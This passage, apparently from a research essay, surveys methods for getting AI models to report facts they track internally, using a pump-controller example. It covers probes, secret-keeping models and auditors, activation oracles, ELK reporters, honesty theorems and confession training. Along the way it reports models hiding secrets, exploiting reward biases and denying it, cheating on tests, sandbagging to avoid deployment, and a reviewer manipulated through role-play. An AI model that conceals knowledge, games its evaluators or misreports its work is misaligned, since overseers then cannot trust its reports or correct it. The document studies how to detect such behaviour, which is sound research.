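Truth meets this requirement, but so does any other property that one statement of each pair has and the other lacks, such as being what a particular person believes. The method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", since swapping all the answers gives the same score. Researchers use a few labelled examples to decide which end is which, and Fabien Roger pointed out in 2023 that some probes with random weights score well with this step alone.

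### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe on models that give false answers under known conditions. They used 12 sets of questions to train language models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition problems, for example, a model given "Bob" had to accept a sum only if the first digit was one too high.

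The researchers fitted probes to Alice's easiest questions, for which people could plausibly supply labels, and tested them on Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true case above a random false one. The best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to imitate Bob and 0.87 for one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between the other two. Across all difficulty levels, it recovered 89%.

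Probes on the network's middle layers mostly kept giving the right answer when Bob's name appeared, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to output. Overseers who picked a late layer because its probe scored well on questions they could check might therefore end up with a probe that gives the same false answers as the model.

Probes fitted without labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the difference when the researchers fitted it only to Alice's easy questions, and 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, as its inventors intended. Mallen and colleagues conclude that not needing labels gives the method no direct advantage, although it seldom mistakenly followed the model's output.

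This is good evidence that a model can give false answers while still representing the truth internally. But the researchers had trained each model to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, so part of its training rewarded it for stating the facts that the probes later recovered. The pump's controller never received a reward for stating the valve's condition. A representation used only to control a lever may be harder to read than one also used to produce the words "true" and "false".

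### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to an agent that uses a fact it doesn't report. They trained three families of language models to act on a piece of information while denying that they had it. Other, smaller language models served as auditors and tried to identify the secret.

| Family | What the model uses but won't reveal | The auditor's task |
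|---|---|---|
| Taboo | a secret word, such as "gold", about which it gives hints | name the word in one guess |
| Side constraint | an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | describe the instruction in five guesses |
| User gender | whether the user is a man or a woman | choose between the two |

The training examples for the Taboo and gender models never stated the secret, so the models had to infer it from clues such as advice that made sense only for a woman. The side-constraint models received a new encoded instruction with each prompt and learned to decode and follow it. On separate tasks that depended on the secret, all three kinds of model did about as well as an ordinary model whose prompt stated the secret openly, so they had learned to use it.

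Some of the auditing methods required only sending the model text and reading its replies. The auditors tried adversarial questions and long prompts full of examples of an assistant revealing secrets. They also began the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is", and let it continue. In a variant of this method, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, on the theory that its training in secrecy applied mainly to the assistant's side.

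Other methods used the model's internals. The logit lens applies the network's final step to activations from a middle layer, to list the words the model would most likely produce if it stopped there. A similar method lists the words whose vectors most resemble the activations. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into components that researchers can describe in words. The researchers also added random noise to the activations, hoping to disrupt the concealment more than the knowledge.

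When the auditors asked about the secret directly, the two methods that began a piece of text for the model to continue worked best, succeeding more than 90% of the time for the side-constraint and gender models. The gender result is less impressive because a random guess is right half the time, and the side-constraint result counted the best of five guesses. Methods that read the models' internals also helped with both families, but less. Noise and long prompts helped little.

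Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed one English word. Starting the model's answer for it worked notably better when the auditor also asked for the word in another language. Reading the internals did worse than expected, and they explain that a model doesn't need the secret to refuse a direct question, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment. Overseers should therefore record activations while the agent is using the fact. For the pump, that means recording when the controller chooses between pump and bypass rather than when it writes the status line.

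The methods that started the model's answer worked because these models could already put their secrets into words. If a controller built on a language model had learned to recognize cracks during pretraining, starting a sentence for it with "The valve is actually" might get it to report a crack. If its training on water had instead produced a new internal state that was never connected to language, it would still finish the sentence, but the ending might have nothing to do with the valve's condition.

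### Asking a second model to read the first

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of other language models. An activation oracle receives the activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples, with questions about hidden instructions, the properties of a text, or the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded. An overseer can then ask for a fact in plain English without fitting a new probe for it.

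They tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. On the Taboo models, the oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internals. On the side constraint, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracles had never before received activations from models with planted secrets, so they had learned something general about reading activations. Still, an overseer who relied on the oracle to identify the Taboo word would be wrong about four times out of five.

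Another test shows that an oracle can miss a lot even when the model is concealing nothing. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person. Three of the models answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time, but the oracles recovered the answers from the models' activations only about 14% of the time. For a fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle recovered them 35% of the time. The first three models' knowledge may have been fragile, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions. Still, a fact that a model can readily state may be hard to find in its activations.

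Oracles also guess when they shouldn't, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. The paper studies whether agreement between several answers to the same question can measure confidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to reduce vague and invented answers, but describe the resulting gain in capability as marginal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training on the activations of models with secret words.

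Bauer and colleagues raise another problem, called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the model's input from the model's activations and work out the answer itself. A correct answer would then show that the oracle knew the fact, but not that the model did. The pump's overseers might not mind, since an oracle that reconstructed the vibration trace could still diagnose the valve for them. But the diagnosis would depend on the oracle's expertise about valves, and an oracle trained on human text might have no more expertise than the overseers do.

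### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations $h$ would affect the final layer at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J$, then calculate

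$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(Jh)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the network's usual step for turning its final activations into scores for words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that the activations make the model more likely to say in general, whether or not it says them this time.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code that contained a bug, the lens showed that the model had detected it. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" although the model had not written that it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved worse, which is evidence that it had been using them. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that had been trained to write malicious code. Other researchers might audit that model without knowing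 its history.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of a model's representations lie outside the set that the lens can read. In a summary of the work, Anthropic adds that when researchers stopped Claude from using this set, it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning. If a controller had learned to open the bypass automatically, the lens might never show the crack. The standard version of the lens also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary represents with a single unit of text, which leaves out many technical terms.

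### Why planted secrets may be easier to find

Most of these tests involve secrets that researchers deliberately put into a model, and narrow training can leave obvious traces. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The Taboo models' activations were then so strongly biased towards the secret word that reading them worked unrealistically well. They corrected this by adding ten times as much ordinary text. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how easily researchers can interpret such test models depends strongly on how the models were trained.

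A planted secret often stays the same across prompts. A Taboo model has one secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever is unusual about the model and combine evidence from many prompts. The valve's condition changes from day to day, and the overseers need a correct reading each morning. The side-constraint models are a closer match to the valve because their secret changes with each prompt, but they receive it as an encoded sentence.

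The researchers also told the auditors what kind of secret each model had, and they could adjust their methods on practice cases with known answers. Adjusting the settings can change the results a lot. A version of the activation oracle with less varied training scored 91% on the gender models at its best setting and 65% at the next best. Overseers without labelled cases would have no way to choose between the two settings.

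Planted secrets are in one respect harder to find than the pump's crack, because Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to hide them, while the pump's controller is merely not rewarded for reporting the crack. If the controller can answer questions, asking it directly might be enough. Overseers can't rely on every agent to answer openly, and an agent's internals can also change so that the methods for reading them give wrong results.

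*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a less artificial case, in which the secrets were not planted for the experiment. The Chinese Qwen3 models know correct facts about politically sensitive subjects, but their developers trained them to conceal these facts. Starting the model's answer for it again worked well for getting it to reveal them, as did giving it examples to follow and training it to be honest. For detecting false answers, asking a language model to classify them worked almost as well as seemed possible, and probes did about as well with less computation. However, the models had learned the facts from human writing, and people could look up the answers.

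### Facts without a human name

In all of these methods, overseers search for something they can already describe, such as a word, an instruction or a crack. An agent that learns from outcomes may use different categories. Since silt and cracks require the same action, the pump's controller may have a single internal state for both.

Suppose the valve is cracked on 20% of mornings and blocked by silt on another 10%. If the overseers collect their labels in a season without silt, a probe that reads this state will flag exactly the mornings when the valve is cracked. Once the silt arrives, a third of its alarms will be false. The overseers could correct the probe by including silted mornings among their examples, but they would first have to think of silt.

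The controller might also track an unnamed quantity that predicts how much water will be lost, such as a mixture of the crack's width, the water's temperature and the pump's wear. Overseers could find such a state by checking which activations predict the tank's level. They could then use it as a warning, and confirm that the controller relies on it by altering it and watching the bypass. They still would not know what it meant, and "Is the valve cracked?" might not have a clear answer in terms of the quantities the controller tracks.

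If two agents with minimal memory succeed at the same tests, Nayebi's result suggests that overseers who understood one could in principle build a dictionary for translating the other. But an engineer who orders repairs has a different task from the pump's controller. The engineer needs to distinguish cracks from silt, and the controller puts both in one category, so relabelling that category can't recover the distinction.

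## Can training make the agent report what it tracks?

The pump's overseers could train the controller to fill in the status line correctly, instead of reading the controller from outside. This changes the example, because someone now scores the line. An inspector checks the valve on some days, and the controller gets a separate reward if its line matches what she finds. The overseers hope it will keep reporting the valve's condition when nobody can check.

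### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues asked what this kind of training might produce. In their vault scenario, the overseers add a "reporter" to the system that predicts the camera's video. The reporter answers questions and can use everything the predictor has computed. The overseers train it on cases where people can be sure of the answer, for example because a weak AI system ran the vault and any tampering was obvious.

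Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's representation and gives the matching description.

Training might instead produce an evaluation simulator, a reporter that uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person would conclude, then gives that as its answer. If the tampering is good enough to fool people, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor represents the tampering.

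The two reporters earn the same score in the training cases, where people reach the right conclusion. If the people supplying the answers ever make a mistake, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know which reporter training would produce, but they thought the uncertainty was reason enough to look for a better method.

The pump example can show the same thing. Suppose the controller now writes its line in the evening, when it can see the flow meter as well as the vibration trace. During training, the inspector checks the valve directly, and the meter always matches what the inspector finds. After training, inspectors see only the meter, which one day jams at "normal".

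| Period | Valve | Meter | What the inspector believes | Line that reports the valve | Line that reports the inspector's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | sound | normal | sound | sound | sound |
| Training | cracked | low | cracked | cracked | cracked |
| Later, meter working | cracked | low | cracked | cracked | cracked |
| Later, meter jammed | cracked | normal | sound | cracked | sound |

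Both ways of filling in the line would have a perfect record after 10,000 days of training, and they would differ only on the day when the overseers most need the report.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalized this problem with causal influence diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues. Their diagram includes the true value $Y$ of the variable in question, the agent's answer $D$ and the evaluator's verdict $E$. The agent earns a reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. In the pump example, an arrow runs from the valve to the inspector's verdict during training, but afterwards the only arrow into her verdict comes from the meter.

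An answer is truthful if $D = Y$. It is honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes:

$$D = \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid \text{observations}).$$

The subscript $A$ means that the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats their calls, he is always honest but occasionally wrong. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they took bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, and his mistake comes from a bad model of the world.

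An honest line can also seem to contradict what the controller does. Suppose the trace leaves a 41% chance of a crack. With the success rates used earlier, opening the bypass is better whenever that chance is above about 18%, so a good controller opens it. But the valve is still more likely to be sound than cracked, so the honest line reads "sound". Overseers who saw both might wrongly accuse the controller of hiding something. To learn about the 41%, they would have to ask for a probability, which would require a different definition of honesty.

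Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The agent's observations must leave only one possible value of $Y$, and the agent must be capable enough to keep its regret below some threshold however the environment changes. By the 2024 theorem of Richens and Everitt, the agent's model approaches the true one as the agent's regret falls. The true model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so once regret is low enough, the agent's model must give it more than one half. The agent's best guess is then always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

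When the trace leaves some doubt about the valve, the theorem doesn't apply, but rewarding true answers still encourages honest ones. To be right as often as possible, an agent should give the answer it considers most probable. So if developers can check the truth, they can reward honesty without seeing the agent's beliefs.

Training for honesty is difficult because the trainers want honest answers even when they can't check them. Friedl and colleagues contrast this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object each time. The lotteries described earlier also require someone to pay out on the bets. Training for honesty is supposed to produce an agent that answers honestly even if nothing depends on its answer.

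### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make mistakes during training. Suppose the pump's inspectors see only the meter from the start, and the meter jams at "normal" in cold weather. If the valve is cracked on 20% of days, and a tenth of those days are cold, the inspectors are wrong on 2% of days. A controller with a thermometer can predict these mistakes. It would earn the reward on 98% of days by reporting the valve's actual condition, and every day by reporting what the inspectors will believe. To get the highest possible score, the controller must therefore write "sound" on some days when it believes the valve is cracked.

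Friedl and colleagues prove that this holds for every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one whose policy is optimal under any change to the environment, provided the evaluator's mistakes are learnable. Mistakes are learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. If the controller had no sign of the cold, it would know only that inspectors miss one crack in ten. Its best guess about the verdict on a cracked valve would still be "cracked", so honesty would remain the best policy. Random mistakes by the inspectors would do no harm for the same reason. Flawed feedback therefore does more damage with a better-informed agent, because it can learn when its evaluators are wrong.

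The theorem applies only to optimal agents. The controller loses 2% of its possible reward by being honest, so a controller with 2% regret could still be honest. How long it would stay honest under further training depends on how well the training removes small losses.

Theorem 5.2 covers the harder case in the table, where the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. The proof relies on the fact that, in every training situation, the same policies are best for giving the true answer and for matching the evaluator. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator is therefore perfectly capable throughout training. If the training method does not favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

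This is an instance of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect, and the programs are simple enough that she makes no mistakes. The trained agent might learn to predict either whether a program is correct or how she would label it. These predictions would differ only for a program with a flaw too subtle for her to find.

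The pump's overseers could jam the meter on some training days and have the inspector look at the valve. This would rule out a controller that copies the meter, but not one that reports whatever the inspector will believe, because on those days the inspector knows the truth. To rule out the second controller through feedback alone, the overseers would need an evaluator who is right in every possible situation, and such an evaluator would not need the status line.

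### What the impossibility result leaves open

The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 is close to its premise. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If we assume this about an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, then nobody can be certain of getting the honest one. The theorem assigns no probability to either result, so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest agent in 999 of 1,000 runs, or in only one.

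The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a training method that is known to favor honest agents over simulators with the same score. Such a preference can come from inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The controller already has an internal state for the valve, and connecting that state to the status line might be easier than learning to imitate an inspector. But if inspectors just read the meter, imitating them is easy too.

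Suppose a reporter multiplies two signals by learned weights, adds the results and writes "cracked" if the total is positive. The controller's valve state is +1 for cracked and −1 for sound, and the meter is +2 for low and −2 for normal. The signals always agree during training. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises the meter's weight twice as fast, because it changes each weight in proportion to the size of its signal. Suppose the weights reach 1 for the valve state and 2 for the meter. On a day when the valve is cracked and the meter is jammed at normal, the total is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, and the reporter writes "sound". If the valve state had been the larger signal, it would have written "cracked". The reporter's inductive bias favors the larger signal, whether or not that signal is more reliable.

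Developers might try to add a bias of their own. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more variable, for instance because they are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. An evaluation simulator can earn this reward without translating anything. It can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider compatible with the video, then answer as if that situation were real. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is too.

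Access to the agent's internals gives overseers another way to distinguish agents that behave identically. They could compare the status line with a probe's reading of the valve state as well as with the inspector's verdict. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback. But the feedback would be only as good as the probe, and training might change the activations that the probe reads without making the agent report more honestly.

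The result also rests on simplifying assumptions, most of which make the problem easier than it is. One is that the developers and the agent share a vocabulary, so that every question refers to a variable in both their models. But the pump's controller might have only one internal state for both cracks and silt, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer about cracks would be. Friedl and colleagues raise this problem and leave it for later work. They also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic.

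Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answer affects only its reward. This holds for a pure report but fails if someone acts on the answer. Theorem 5.2 does not need this assumption.

### Paying for confessions

Researchers have also tried to train language models to report things they would otherwise leave out. Such an experiment can test whether training elicits latent knowledge only if it uses facts that the people or programs giving the feedback can't check, but that the researchers can check afterwards.

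OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that adds a second output, called a confession, after a model's answer. A message asks the model to list the instructions its answer should have followed, state whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then confesses therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for confessing.

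OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as exploiting flawed tests or ignoring instructions. On average, the probability that the model misbehaved and didn't confess was 4.4%. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then confessed. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

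In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) say they think a model trained to confess will usually find it easier to be honest than to exploit mistakes by the reward model that scores its confessions. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance. The model then does better on the task by cheating. But if it cheated, it can show exactly how, and the reward model can easily check this. Even if falsely denying it would work half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the reward model accepts it more than half the time.

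OpenAI tested this idea by using the same weak judge to judge both answers and confessions. The tasks required sentences with specific numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. But the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

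In this experiment, the judge had no correct answers to consult and could not reliably find the failures without help, though a stronger evaluator could. To that extent, the experiment meets the condition that the source of the feedback can't check the fact. But once a confession points to a sentence with the wrong number of words, even a weak judge can confirm the error.

The reward can favor a false report when only the controller can detect a crack, from a vibration trace that nobody else can interpret. Suppose a judge who sees a normal meter accepts the report "cracked" 30% of the time and "sound" 90% of the time. The reward then favors writing "sound" even when the controller detects a crack. A model could also report a minor fault and leave out a serious one if the judge would not notice.

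In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to report that the misbehaviour had made it miss an objective, instead of reporting that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred.

The results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model was warned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. Anyone with an answer key could find the wrong answers, but it's harder to tell from outside why the model gave them.

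Most of the missed confessions in the original tests happened because the model hadn't noticed its mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. Confession training can't recover a fact that the model doesn't track. Barak and colleagues add that a model might honestly answer the questions they ask without volunteering anything they didn't know to ask about. The controller might confess to ignoring an instruction about pressure and never mention that the leak has reached the neighbour's well.

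### An honest reviewer inside the model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the honest reporter into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The model writes its answer with the adapter off. With the adapter on, it then reviews the answer and ends the review with "pass" or "fail". Training the adapter can't change the answers, because the adapter is off when the model writes them.

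They designed the training data to avoid producing an evaluation simulator. They reasoned that if a reviewer who saw only the answer could write the training reviews, the adapter would most easily learn to imitate that reviewer. So they gave the model each task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request to avoid upsetting the user. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw both versions and wrote the reviews. By comparing the versions, it could tell when the instructions had influenced an answer, which a reviewer who saw only the answer could not do.

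The main test used a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. Half of the answers under review exploited one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Flags answers that exploit a bias | Passes clean answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
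| The trained model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their overall accuracy of 96% with a baseline near 0%, but a model that denies everything is right about half of these answers. The ordinary model is a more informative comparison because it could judge only by the visible text. But the 24-point difference doesn't come only from inside knowledge, since the ordinary model also lacked the training in how to review. Dietz and colleagues trained each version of the adapter once and reported the best of two to four ways of asking for the review.

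The written reviews are stronger evidence. They often described the specific bias the model had exploited, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. None of these biases appeared in the adapter's training data, and Claude would have had no information about them, so a reporter that only imitated Claude's reviews would have been unlikely to name them. This suggests that the adapter learned something closer to the direct translator, at least for facts of this kind.

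Of the three methods, this one comes closest to a test on facts that the trainers couldn't check. The adapter's training never rewarded correct statements about the biases, and the researchers could score the reviews only because they knew which biases others had planted. But people had already described these biases in words, and in many reviews the model even named a fictional Oxford study connected with them. A controller that learned to recognize cracks from vibrations might have no such words.

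It is also unclear which of the model's internal states the reviewer used. In the most accurate version, the adapter reprocessed the whole conversation, so it read slightly different activations from those that had produced the answer. When Dietz and colleagues made it read the original activations, overall accuracy fell to between 85% and 87%. The reviewer may therefore have relied more on what the model knew about its general habits than on a record of what it was doing when it wrote that answer, whereas the pump's overseers would need a report on one valve on one day.

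The method worked well on most kinds of misbehaviour that Dietz and colleagues left out of the training, but very badly on invented statistics. They suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, which would leave the reviewer nothing to report. A researcher's automated tool could also manipulate the reviewer directly, usually through role-play involving hypnosis. When the request for a review was general, the tool needed about four attempts on average.

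### Describing a better evaluator

An evaluation simulator would do no harm if it simulated an evaluator who knew the truth. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to use this. During training, they label each task with a description of how good the feedback will be. After training, they use a label that describes a better evaluator than any the model has encountered.

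In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. When the user was right, it received 0 for disagreeing and the larger of 1 and $s$ for agreeing. $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and was labeled as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%.

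The average value of $s$ is 1, so a model without the label earns the same on average by always agreeing as by always telling the truth, about 1.06 per question. Like the pump's original reward, this one doesn't distinguish between the two rules. The label breaks the tie, because truth pays more when the level is below 67% and agreement pays more when it is above. (These figures leave out a bonus for varied answers, which the researchers reduced steadily over the whole of training.)

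| Training | Agrees with wrong sums | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These results come from tests with a suggestibility level of 0%, which never occurred in training. The averages for correct labels combine six training runs that learned to follow the label with three that stayed about as agreeable as before. The trainers could check every sum, and in about half of the training cases a model that read the label already earned more reward by correcting the user. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend a pattern from moderately reliable evaluators to a very reliable one, but not that it will reveal facts that no evaluator ever rewarded it for stating.

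In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted texts with labels that described the slant, then used the label "unbiased". An automated grader judged the model even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Even-handedness is also a matter of style, and a reader can judge it from the text.

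For the pump, the labels during training might be "the inspector sees only the meter" and "the inspector has seen the valve". After training, the overseers would use "the inspector knows the true state of everything in the pumping station". Harris and colleagues recognize that a model might not take this label literally, and could instead use it to predict which real evaluator will score it, discounting a description that no real evaluator fits. They expect a model to give the label some weight, because the labels were informative in training, but they say they are uncertain. If the meter were jammed and nobody could see the valve, no real inspector would fit the description, and a controller that had learned this could go back to writing "sound".
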